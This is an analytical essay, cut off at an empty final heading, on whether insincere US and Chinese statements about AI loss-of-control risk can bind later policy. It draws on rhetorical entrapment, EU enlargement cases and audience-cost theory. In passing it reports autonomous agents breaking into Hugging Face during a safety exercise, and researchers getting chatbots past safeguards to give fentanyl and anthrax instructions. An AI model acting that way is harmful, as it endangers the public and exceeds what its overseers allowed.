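# Whether insincere government statements on AI risk constrain later policy

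## The claim that insincere words can bind a government

Since 2023, the governments of the United States, Britain and China have made official statements about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain it. Governments make some of these statements for tactical advantage, whether or not they believe them. Some researchers who study international norms argue that such statements can still constrain a government later, because other people quote them back to it. The opposing view is that governments abandon such statements as soon as it suits them.

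A meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 is a good example of what is in dispute. On 19 November the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told Donald Trump that their two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an account in a Chinese state newspaper. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more specific, namely that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted this among the major achievements of the trip, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records. (He spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred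 name for AI.)

The terms of the military agreement are unclear. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Global Times reported Xi's general line about human control but nothing about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent's wording also changed within one interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and then to the launch of a "major military operation". Read literally, the first version covers software that helps a junior officer pick a target, but the last does not.

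Observers also had reasons to doubt that either man meant it. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported, and three days earlier his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Beijing badly wanted those curbs to stop, which is how the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains Xi's unusual warmth in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump's party had lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and James Chen, who teaches diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump "desperately needed a win". None of this proves that either president was insincere, in the sense of not intending to act on what he said, but each had reason to say it regardless.

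### The claim, step by step, and its rival

If the US military wants an AI system in 2028 that can launch a major strike without human approval, could the Shenzhen agreement be an obstacle?

On the binding view, an insincere statement could constrain later policy in roughly the following way. A government says something because saying it brings an advantage. Journalists record the statement, other governments cite it, and the speaker cannot erase it. Later, someone with a stake in the matter, such as a Chinese negotiator, a senator, an ally or an American general who dislikes the new system, quotes the statement to demand that the government act on it. The government can deny that it ever promised anything, or announce that the promise no longer holds, but either answer harms it with an audience it needs. If complying would harm it less, the government changes its policy.

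Any of these steps can fail. The Shenzhen case is weak because anyone who invokes the military agreement will have to quote a television interview with a Treasury Secretary. The September 2026 agreement on an AI dialogue is much harder to deny because both governments published the text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) places the White House and State Council versions side by side, and they are nearly identical except that one uses "SI" and the other "AI".

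Political scientists use the term "rhetorical action" for the strategic, self-serving use of arguments that appeal to shared norms. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* gives the example of how Volodymyr Zelenskyy has pressed Ukraine's application to join the European Union. Rhetorical action may lead to "rhetorical entrapment", in which an actor must act in line with its earlier arguments when it would now prefer not to. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) used this idea to explain why EU governments that would have settled for trade agreements opened membership talks with Central and Eastern European states.

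The rival claim is that a statement that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can enforce lasts only as long as it serves the government's interests. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of short forecasts by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, comes close to this view. James Lewis says that none of China's past commitments have "particularly come to fruition". Elly Rostoum recalls the mid-2010s deal under which the United States and China were to stop hacking each other, and says that any force it may have had is pretty much gone.

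These are brief remarks, and Lewis does not say which commitments he has in mind. The hacking deal also damages the binding claim less than it seems to, since an agreement that has lapsed after ten years may still have restrained someone in the second or third. But a prediction by their colleague Kevin Allison held up well. He expected "at best" a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks. He argued that the two governments define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. Four days later, Washington announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If Allison is right about the definitions, commitments could fail without being openly repudiated, because both governments could go on saying "human control" for decades and each mean something different by it.

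The two claims predict different behaviour only when a government would rather not do what it said. American commanders may well want a person to approve every major strike for reasons of their own, and if so, their restraint is not evidence about Shenzhen.

### Who doubts whom

Doubts about sincerity are mutual. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, questions American motives, using the example of Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic opened only to selected institutions in April 2026. Dong writes that the standards for calling such a model dangerous come mostly from US institutions, and that access follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Dong also argues that terms like "safety case" (a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use) have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial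 policy" and make export controls sound respectable. According to Asia Times (2026), other Chinese commentators said bluntly that the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead.

Dong says plainly that frontier models pose real dangers in cyber, biological and chemical security. Dong's complaint is that the same vocabulary serves two purposes and an outsider can't tell which one it is serving. That seems fair, but it also limits what the Mythos example can show, because a company that sincerely feared its model would restrict access too.

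Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, doubted Beijing in much the same way in late 2025 and advised readers to expect "China first, not safety first". As part of his evidence, he and his colleagues got leading Chinese chatbots to give instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. This is evidence more about the companies than about the state's intentions. Better evidence is an expert commentary that accompanied a new safety framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China. It described the framework as a way to "gain international trust" and so prepare the ground for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

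The commentary does establish a tactical motive. It does not establish insincerity, and may even count against it a little, since a state that wants foreigners to trust its AI has some reason to make the AI trustworthy. There is a further wrinkle in Colville's argument. He notes that open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, are hard to make safe, and that Xi promised at a summit in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation with the world. That promise, he writes, rules out a U-turn. So a writer who gives little weight to Beijing's words on safety takes it for granted that Xi's words on open source have tied him down. (It may of course be the strategy behind the promise that rules out the U-turn.)

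The question of sincerity may not have an answer, because governments are not single minds. Bessent had to play down his differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions in the same interview where he announced the Shenzhen agreement. Colville allows that some Chinese scientists want cooperation for the sake of safety and that their government may want it for other reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that the Chinese side seemed to treat earlier official talks on AI mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security and technology. Those are motives for talking, not quite beliefs about AI risk.

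If insincere words can bind a government, negotiators need not settle what leaders believe. Even when they suspect a statement is insincere, they can work on its wording, how widely it circulates and whether a scheduled meeting, report or body will review compliance. Krebs and Jackson's *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007) similarly advises scholars to leave aside unanswerable questions about motive and examine what actors say, in what contexts and to which audiences.

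Dong proposes verification as another way around the problem of belief. Dong points out that the Cold War powers agreed on arms control before they trusted each other, by relying on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections. For AI, the equivalents would be tests that third parties can repeat and records of a model's actions that nobody can secretly alter. Verification fits reasonably well with relying on public statements, since governments have to commit themselves to something before an inspector can check it. But Dong also thinks that the systems for verifying AI are at an early stage, and until they are in place, more depends on what governments say.

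A government could lose a lot by wrongly assuming that insincere words bind other governments. Lewis and colleagues expected Xi to seek concessions from Trump while giving up as little as possible. A government that loosened its chip controls in return for a sentence about human control would be making a large concession, and would want to know how much that sentence would constrain the other side.

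### Degrees of constraint, and a test

"Constraint" covers any effect of an earlier statement on later policy, and effects differ a great deal in size. It helps to put the possible fates of a statement on a scale, from no constraint to the most:

1. The government drops the statement in silence.
2. The government reverses itself but has to justify the reversal.
3. Officials go on repeating the wording, even if policy has drifted away from it.
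4. A procedure or body that came out of the statement survives, for instance a yearly meeting or a hotline.
5. The government acts against its present preference.

Only the last of these is full rhetorical entrapment. The third is easy to overrate. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Washington in September 2026 that the two sides should maintain human control over AI. He said much the same in Shenzhen eight weeks later. The repetition is not evidence of constraint, because there is no sign that Beijing had come to prefer anything else in between. The fourth step is more solid, because officials would find the staff, routines and rules behind a working body harder to abandon than a phrase. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the new incident channel would probably need dedicated technical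 staff and rules in each country requiring companies to report serious incidents.

Evidence that words bound a government requires an earlier statement, a later preference against it, someone who invokes the statement, and a change in conduct that interests or events do not explain. The change can be small. A minister who has to defend a reversal before a hostile committee counts at step two, because he would rather not do it. The Shenzhen agreement doesn't yet qualify at any step, since neither government has openly come to prefer the opposite.

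Historians can usually document the first three conditions from speeches, minutes and memoirs. The last is the hardest to show because it is a claim about what would have happened if the government had never spoken. Other events can also explain a policy. VOA describes how nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026. If Washington now tightens controls on such agents, the break-in is enough to explain the change without a presidential statement. Governments also tend to promise what they already half intend to do, so their words and conduct will often match when neither has influenced the other. And a government that gives way reluctantly has every reason to say afterwards that it acted from conviction.

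One remedy is to work out first what interests and bargaining power alone would have produced, and to credit the words only with the rest. Schimmelfennig applies this method to the European Community's eastern enlargement. Of the Community's twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. The applicants had almost nothing to bargain with, since most of them did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the EU, while the whole region made up no more than about 5 percent of the EU's external trade. He concludes that self-interest predicts only trade association, so the membership talks of 1998 need another explanation. The method depends on which interests the analyst counts. Britain had little to gain economically from enlargement, and Schimmelfennig explains its support by a hope that a wider Community would be a looser one. That is plausible,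 but an ingenious analyst can find an interest behind almost any decision, and would then never credit words with any effect.

### The main statements, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and Xi presents China's Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: Britain, the United States, China and other governments endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk.
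- November 2023: Biden and Xi agree in San Francisco to start government talks on AI, an agreement to which Fudan University traces the present dialogue.
- May 2024: American and Chinese delegations hold those talks in Geneva; Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch of technical experts and political officials.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
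- May 2026: China's foreign ministry confirms that Trump and Xi have agreed on a dialogue between their governments, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: Trump and Xi establish the dialogue and an incident channel in Washington. The White House says that they also agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
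- November 2026: Xi repeats in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent announces the agreement on military decisions.

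## How arguments trap speakers who do not believe them

A theory of rhetorical entrapment has to explain why a government that never meant what it said would mind when others catch it out. Schimmelfennig's answer is that governments want to remain respected members of their community. In his account, they still want whatever suits them on particular questions, such as beef imports or regional subsidies, regardless of the community's values.

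A group of governments shares a standard of legitimacy, meaning an idea of which aims and conduct are acceptable in a member. Members have to justify their policies by this standard whatever their real reasons are, and those whose interests happen to fit it gain legitimacy without having to change anything. Over the years members speak up for the standard, some because they believe in it and some because it is convenient. When an issue arises on which some of them would rather ignore the standard, their opponents publicly point out that their conduct doesn't match their earlier statements. Members who believe in the standard feel ashamed and fall into line. The others also give way, or at least stop objecting, because a government known for invoking principles only when it benefits will find it harder to win the next argument.

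An argument can trap speakers without changing their minds. Schimmelfennig describes the result as silencing, in which opponents of a policy keep their preference but stop voicing it. The theory therefore fits insincere statements well, but it is hard to test because the main evidence will be that certain people did not say certain things. He concedes that he cannot show directly that worry about reputation influenced anyone, but he claims that the public record matches what we would expect if it had.

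### Eastern enlargement

After 1989, the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe asked to join the European Community (later the EU). Nine of its twelve members wanted to put off any commitment, and much of their reluctance was about farming. The candidates' economic output equaled only 3 percent of the EU's, but their productive land equaled 44 percent. Farm and regional subsidies made up around 80 percent of the Community budget. Without reform, the budget would have had to grow by between 20 percent and two-thirds, depending on the estimate. With reform, Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland would have lost out. France had a different concern, that the newcomers would side with Germany.

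The two ordinary ways to win over a reluctant EU member are to pay it or to threaten to go ahead without it, but Schimmelfennig argues that neither was available. The big contributors to the budget fiercely opposed raising the spending ceiling, so they were unwilling to pay for anyone's consent. Germany could not credibly threaten to build a separate union with its eastern neighbours, because they accounted for about 9 percent of its trade and its EU partners for well over half. The applicants could warn that exclusion would bring chaos, migration and crime, but they could not credibly threaten to cause these problems while trying to reform their countries.

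At first the eastern countries got only association with the Community. The first agreements, concluded in December 1991, recognised membership as the final objective of the associated countries but not of the Community. They opened trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the goods in which the eastern countries could compete. During the talks Portugal blocked concessions on textiles, France on beef and Spain on steel.

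The applicants could draw on a long record of statements. Under the Community's founding treaty, any European state could apply to join. Western leaders had spoken of a united Europe throughout the Cold War, when doing so had no practical consequences for them because the Soviet bloc countries were in no position to apply. François Mitterrand, who later became the most prominent sceptic among the leaders as president of France, had himself called the western Community a "second-best option" that could not represent all of Europe. In December 1989 the heads of government declared in Strasbourg that their objective was to overcome the continent's divisions. None of them had explicitly promised membership, but the new governments in the east read the declaration as though they had.

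They also cited precedents. The Community had included a clause about future membership in its 1960s agreements with Greece and Turkey, and it had admitted Spain and Portugal for mainly political reasons. Supporters inside the Community made the same case. Margaret Thatcher said in 1990 that one could not call these countries part of Europe and then say the Community was too exclusive to admit them. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained in 1991 about people who made fine speeches with a sob in their voice on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

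France shows this pressure most clearly. According to the memoirs of Mitterrand's adviser Hubert Védrine, the president felt morally awkward as long as he resisted enlargement. In 1991 his government declared, in separate treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, that it supported their joining the European Community, but it kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. The Hungarian prime minister, József Antall, then announced that he trusted Mitterrand's word, which Mitterrand could hardly contradict.

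The European Union moved towards enlargement in small steps. The Commission added a line to the draft association agreements saying that the agreements would help the applicants towards accession. This went beyond its instructions, but no member formally objected. In June 1992 it submitted a report that treated accession almost as an agreed goal. The governments barely discussed the report but attached it to their summit conclusions. A year later, in Copenhagen, they agreed that the associated countries "shall become members" once they had stable democratic institutions and a working market economy and could take on EU law. In March 1998 they opened accession negotiations with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia.

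Each of these steps required little of the governments at the time, but made it more awkward to refuse the next. The reluctant members resisted on the details instead. Alan Mayhew, a close observer, noticed that at summit after summit leaders hardly argued about accession itself but found it very hard to agree on minor trade concessions. So the old statements settled that the applicants would eventually get in, but not on what terms.

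This is good evidence that rhetoric mattered, but there are two reasons for caution. First, *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova et al. 2024), a debate among six political scientists including Schimmelfennig, notes that some scholars dispute his premise that interests and bargaining power alone would not have led to membership. If they would have, rhetoric is not needed to explain the outcome. Second, Ulrich Sedelmeier, another of the six, has argued in his own work that European leaders used these arguments sincerely and so trapped themselves. The public record would look much the same whether or not they were sincere, because in both cases a government says something, others repeat it back, and it complies. But if Sedelmeier is right, the most famous case of entrapment is weak evidence that arguments can trap speakers who never believed them.

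Fear of an audience cost at home, meaning voters punishing leaders for a broken promise, doesn't explain the outcome. No government risked losing an election by opposing enlargement, and in the member states only the admission of Hungary and Poland had the support of more than half of those polled.

### Turkey

Turkey was a much less promising candidate. It was poorer and more agricultural than any member state, it had more than 70 million people, most of them Muslim, and its democracy was unstable. Christian Democratic parties in several countries ruled out Turkish membership on cultural grounds. The EU still opened accession talks with Turkey in October 2005.

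The European Economic Community committed itself in 1963 to examine the possibility of Turkish accession. In 1997 the EU left Turkey off its list of candidates, saying that the country did not meet the political criteria. Two years later it reversed itself, although the human rights situation had barely improved. In the meantime, Turkey had retaliated by suspending talks on Cyprus and threatening to keep the EU from using NATO facilities, and a new government in Germany and a new foreign minister in Greece were friendlier to its application. These developments, rather than entrapment, account for the reversal.

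But the 1999 decision to make Turkey a candidate had consequences that its opponents probably did not want. The EU now had to judge Turkey by the criteria it applied to every other candidate, which covered democracy and human rights but not religion. In 2002 the EU's leaders promised to open talks "without delay" if Turkey met the political criteria by the end of 2004. Turkey then reformed its courts, put its army under firmer civilian control and extended the rights of its Kurdish minority, and the Commission reported that Turkey had done enough.

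By 2005 the opponents of Turkish membership were stronger than they had been for years. French and Dutch voters had rejected the proposed European constitution, Cyprus had become a member, and Angela Merkel, who had campaigned for a "privileged partnership" with Turkey instead of membership, was about to become German chancellor. The opponents tried and failed to get an alternative to membership written into the framework for the talks. They could not deny Turkey's reforms or say openly that the criteria had never been the real issue.

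This case perhaps supports the binding claim better than Poland or Hungary does. The EU made a concession in 1999 largely for strategic reasons, and within six years that concession had led governments to an outcome they did not want.

Turkey's advantage in the argument did not last. In 2006 it refused to admit ships and aircraft from Cyprus, although it had signed a protocol extending its customs union with the EU to the island. This time Turkey's supporters had no answer, and they went along with a decision to leave eight of the negotiating chapters unopened. Turkish democracy later deteriorated badly. The two sides agreed in 2016 to revive the accession process as part of a deal on refugees, but little came of it, and the EU froze the negotiations in 2018.

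The promise to Turkey was conditional, and a conditional promise constrains the speaker only while the other side meets the conditions. A government that regrets such a promise can wait and hope that the other side fails to meet them.

### Four conditions

The theory does not predict entrapment everywhere. It comes with four conditions, and the EU of the 1990s met all of them unusually well.

For an argument to trap a government that does not believe it, the government and its critics must belong to a community with strong shared values, because a government that shares no values with its critics loses nothing when they call it unprincipled. A regional organisation whose members see it as a union of democracies meets this condition, but a worldwide technical body, such as one that coordinates radio frequencies, probably would not.

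For insincere arguments to trap governments, the governments must also meet often and over a long period. Governments that meet every month are more likely to notice when one of them contradicts itself, and that government will have to face the others again. If two delegations meet only once, neither loses much by arguing inconsistently.

For an argument to trap speakers who do not believe it, the issue should touch on the community's purpose. Governments that felt unable to oppose EU enlargement in public were still willing to fight over beef and steel, and they suffered no obvious disgrace for it. Decisions about membership raise the question of what the members have in common more readily than trade quotas do.

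Finally, the norm has to be clear and legitimate. The theory borrows here from the international lawyer Thomas Franck, who held that a rule pulls states towards compliance when its meaning is definite, rituals and formal marks of authority back it, similar cases are treated alike, and it connects to more fundamental rules. The rule that "any European state" may apply to join the EU is fairly definite by diplomatic standards, although the EU has always refused to say exactly where Europe ends. The less definite a rule is, the easier it is for a government under pressure to claim that it has complied all along.

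These conditions are hard to meet, and rivals such as the United States and China clearly do not share a community like Europe's. If insincere statements can constrain such governments, they would have to do so through some other mechanism.

### Other accounts of the same effect

In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson treat rhetoric as a form of coercion. Their model has a claimant, an opponent and a public watching the two. The claimant tries to frame the issue so that the opponent cannot find a reply the public would accept. If the claimant succeeds, the opponent has to concede, whatever it believes and whether or not it feels any shame.

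One example involves the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Israeli leaders had long linked full citizenship to military service. Druze campaigners pointed to their service and asked for the rights that were meant to come with it. Officials who would have preferred to refuse could not say that service did not matter, because their own public thought it did. Arab citizens who did not serve could not use the same argument, however strong their case on other grounds.

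In Krebs and Jackson's version, the accuser and the accused need not belong to the same community. Somebody has to hold the norm, but it can be a third party, such as a parliament or an ally. Thomas Risse raises a related point against Schimmelfennig in the debate by Leuffen and colleagues. He questions where a norm would get its force if everyone were only pretending to respect it, and thinks that at least some influential part of the audience must believe in it. That seems right, and it means that evidence about the audience matters more than evidence about a speaker's sincerity.

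Risse also developed the "spiral model" with Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). It describes five phases through which repressive governments may come to respect human rights. They begin with repression, then deny that outsiders have any business criticising them. Under pressure they make tactical concessions, perhaps releasing some prisoners or signing a convention, with no intention of going further. Later they formally accept human rights norms, and in the last phase they mostly follow them.

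The middle phase is the most relevant to insincere statements. A government that signs a convention to quieten its critics has stopped denying that the norm applies to it, and the argument moves on to whether it is complying. Its concessions also give domestic opposition groups some room to organise and a text to quote. The Soviet bloc's acceptance of human rights language in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the usual example. In this account, the constraint on the government depends largely on these groups, so it should be much weaker where a government can keep them from forming.

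*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), by the same scholars and their colleagues, revised this optimistic model. It accepts that many governments commit to norms without going on to comply with them. It argues that whether a committed state complies depends on factors such as its type of regime, its control over its own territory, how many separate officials would have to change their behaviour, and how vulnerable it is to outside pressure. The book counts a desire for international approval as a vulnerability, alongside dependence on aid or trade.

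Jon Elster, a political theorist who studied the assemblies that wrote the American constitution of 1787 and the French one of 1791, described what he called "the civilising force of hypocrisy". Speakers in a public debate cannot simply say that a proposal would make them richer, so they have to present it as good for everyone, or for some group defined by a principle. To be convincing, they have to ask for something a little different from what they want, because a proposal that matched their private interest too neatly would look self-serving. Once they have appealed to a principle, they cannot easily drop it when it no longer suits them.

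Some of this effect comes before anyone accuses the speaker, because needing a respectable reason changes what the speaker proposes. Schimmelfennig takes from Elster the idea that having to appear both impartial and consistent can constrain speakers considerably. But Elster did not think publicity always improved matters. A politician who has taken a bad position in public may find it harder to back down.

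### Ways out

Governments accused of inconsistency often defend themselves by invoking the norm they are accused of breaking. Jennifer Dixon's *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (2017) describes a range of responses. A state can ignore the norm, argue that it does not apply to its own case, reinterpret what it requires, or profess support for it while changing nothing. All of these are easier to defend than saying openly that the norm is wrong.

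Speakers can escape this trap by keeping a word and changing what it means. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister for most of the period since 2010, called his system an "illiberal democracy", which let him keep claiming to be a democrat while he dismantled much of what other EU members meant by democracy.

A government can also accept the norm as it is usually understood but deny that it applies to the present case. In the early 1990s, opponents of eastern enlargement could say with some truth that the applicants were not ready. Schimmelfennig points out that this did them little good, because supporters were asking only for a commitment to eventual membership. The same move has worked better over refugees. Sandra Lavenex, in the debate by Leuffen and colleagues, says that the EU proclaims a right to asylum but makes it very hard for non-European refugees to reach places where they could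 claim it. She calls this organised hypocrisy, meaning that words and conduct are kept separate. Schimmelfennig replies that the EU's membership norms cover European states and not people from elsewhere, so its critics have less to hold against it. That may explain why the EU isn't trapped by its words, but the refugees' claim rests on asylum law and not on the rules for joining the EU, so it is hard to see how his reply helps them.

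During enlargement, governments most often tried to escape the argument by appealing to a rival norm. France insisted that the Community should deepen its integration before admitting new members, and in 1997 Belgium, France and Italy declared that institutional reform was an indispensable condition of enlargement. This was an effective reply to the British, who hoped that a bigger Community would be a weaker one. It did not work on Germany, which wanted both deeper integration and enlargement. The three governments were also careful to add that they were not trying to block any country from joining.

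Much also depends on who makes the accusation. Opponents could dismiss Thatcher's arguments as an attempt to dilute the Community, but attacking Václav Havel, a dissident who had become Czech president, would have hurt them more than him. A superpower accused of hypocrisy by a rival will usually find it easier to discredit its accuser than France did.

A government can also escape the trap through ambiguity, which it can prepare in advance. NATO declared in Bucharest in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, but gave no date. *Robust and Rhetorical Action* finds that the alliance then kept up the appearance of a commitment for years while denying both countries full membership, even though they invoked its liberal values against it throughout. The paper is a useful corrective to the account of EU enlargement, because the Bucharest declaration was at least as explicit as anything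 the EU had said before 1993.

Speakers escape the trap most completely by leaving the community, or by staying in it and no longer caring what the other members think. Arguments about European values have little effect on a leader whose support at home comes from defying Brussels.

### The theory after 2022

Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The EU had always refused to offer it membership, and to ratify an earlier agreement with Ukraine, the Netherlands had secured a statement from all member states that the agreement did not promise membership. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, was still non-committal when he addressed the Ukrainian parliament that spring. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, Zelenskyy then asked Rutte to say publicly whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the EU. In June 2022 the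 EU made Ukraine a candidate, and in December 2023 its leaders agreed to open negotiations.

Antoaneta Dimitrova argues in Leuffen and colleagues that Ukraine's rhetoric was an important part of why the EU moved toward admitting it. The obvious alternative explanation is fear of Russia. She answers that the EU had worried about Russian influence in the Western Balkans for years without speeding up accession there, and that the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without making it a comparable offer. These are fair points, but neither separates the effect of Ukraine's arguments from the effect of the war's shock, and she calls her explanation tentative. *Narrating Europe's future history through collective memory and emotions* attributes the same decisions to the feelings and memories that the invasion stirred up. Scicluna, in *Framing wartime enlargement*, finds that EU leaders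 have talked about enlargement far more since the invasion but still present it as a process in which candidates must earn their place. If so, they can still hold Ukraine back by saying it has not met the conditions, as they did with Turkey.

In *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, Hunter, Wunsch and Bélanger coded more than 1,700 statements on enlargement from European Parliament debates between 2019 and 2024 to see who changed their language. Members who already favoured enlargement became more committed and extended their arguments from Ukraine to Moldova and Georgia. Sceptics did not come to support it. Members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group urged caution at first, but once public opinion had settled in Ukraine's favour, they mostly stopped mentioning the country, referring to it only eight times after June 2022.

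Hunter and colleagues describe this silence as an escape from the trap. On Schimmelfennig's theory, it looks more like the trap working, since he expects successful rhetoric to silence opponents. The disagreement arises partly because the effect of silence depends on the speaker's position. A government with a veto lets the decision through by saying nothing, while an opposition party gives up very little and can start objecting again when the mood changes.

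The least comfortable results for the theory come from Sedelmeier's contribution to Leuffen and colleagues. He collected eleven episodes in which a member state blocked a candidate for the EU or NATO, from France's rejection of Britain in 1963 to Hungary's delay of Sweden's entry to NATO, which ended in 2024. A veto counts against the theory if the government could not justify it by the community's norms and was itself a reasonably sound liberal democracy, since such a government ought to have been open to shame. In his table, three episodes fit the theory, four contradict it and four are unclear. (Elsewhere in his text he counts Bulgaria's veto of North Macedonia as a contradiction, while the table leaves it unclear.)

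Greece is responsible for two of the four contradictions. It kept Macedonia out of NATO from 2008 and blocked its EU talks from 2009 because it objected to the country's name. It held out until 2018, and the country is now called North Macedonia. Greece was a democracy in a dense, long-lived community, and this was the kind of issue on which, according to the theory, shame should work.

Schimmelfennig replies that formal vetoes are a poor sample, because EU institutions tend not to bring a proposal to a decision when they know someone will block it. He also thinks the members' agreement on liberal democracy as the test for membership broke down after about 2005, under pressure from referendums, populist parties and weaker candidates. This is plausible, but it narrows the theory considerably. If the trap holds only while members agree on the norm, a government can also escape an old statement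 by waiting until the consensus behind it has gone. Schimmelfennig sees conditions after the invasion as more favourable than they had been for a long time, but he expects attention to return to the candidates' shortcomings if the military threat recedes.

Schimmelfennig and Risse largely agree about leaders who no longer seek approval. Orbán threatened for weeks to veto opening talks with Ukraine, then left the room in December 2023 so that the others could decide without him. By then, the Commission had released €10.2 billion in frozen funds for Hungary. Risse and Schimmelfennig suggest that the remaining option with such a leader is to try to persuade his public directly with counter-arguments.

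## What it costs a government to go back on its word

Research on military crises describes a mechanism that works without the community of shared values that Schimmelfennig's requires. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support among people with power over him, such as voters, legislators or the other members of a politburo. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon called this loss an audience cost. It comes on top of whatever the leader loses by giving up the thing in dispute.

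Fearon modeled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs rise as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is not prepared to fight therefore has a reason to back down early, so one who stays in is probably prepared to fight. His rival could not learn this from a private threat, because a leader can withdraw one without penalty.

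*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks, 2008) gives two reasons why an audience might punish a leader for backing down, even if it never wanted a war. A failed bluff may weaken the country in its next negotiation, so even people who were glad the leader backed down have a motive to replace him. They may also take the failed bluff as a sign that he is incompetent. Neither reason requires the audience to share any values with the foreign government that received the threat.

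### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. He can tie his hands by creating audience costs, which he incurs only if he fails to follow through. He can also sink costs by spending money at the start, for example to mobilise troops, which he doesn't get back whatever he does next.

Only tied hands could explain how words constrain later policy. A government that spends a billion dollars on a laboratory for testing AI shows that it cares about testing. But the money is spent whether or not the government acts on the laboratory's findings, so it is about as free to ignore them as it was before. A public promise to act on the findings requires no spending when it is made, but the government would suffer more for ignoring them later.

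Tying hands also seems better for the speaker than sinking costs. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, explain that a state loses its sunk costs whatever happens, but incurs an audience cost only if someone challenges it and it backs down. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands, even though this can lock them into a war.

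Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. These differences leave room for two more mechanisms. A government incurs installment costs in the future whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. It incurs reducible costs in advance but recovers some of them if it follows through. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive to build but make a war less costly if the government does fight.

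CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit.

| Mechanism | When the government pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public promises to test models |
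| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing rules for algorithms, facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Some of these placements are debatable. A government can repeal a licensing rule and stop paying for it, so much of the cost of licensing seems to lie in the future. More importantly, the table classifies kinds of cost but doesn't estimate their size. A policy statement ties a government's hands only to the extent that somebody will penalize it for dropping the statement. CSET did recognize that such penalties can surprise the government that made the statement, and warned that American talk of "democratic AI" could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

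Quek also ran experiments on how much these costs add to credibility. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which Country X threatens Country Z with war over a piece of territory. The scenario put the cost of X's signal at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2. The countries were unnamed and the costs were bare numbers, so the results are weak evidence of how a foreign ministry would react. They suggest, though, that people may treat a slightly costly promise much as they treat a free one.

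### A model of an insincere promise

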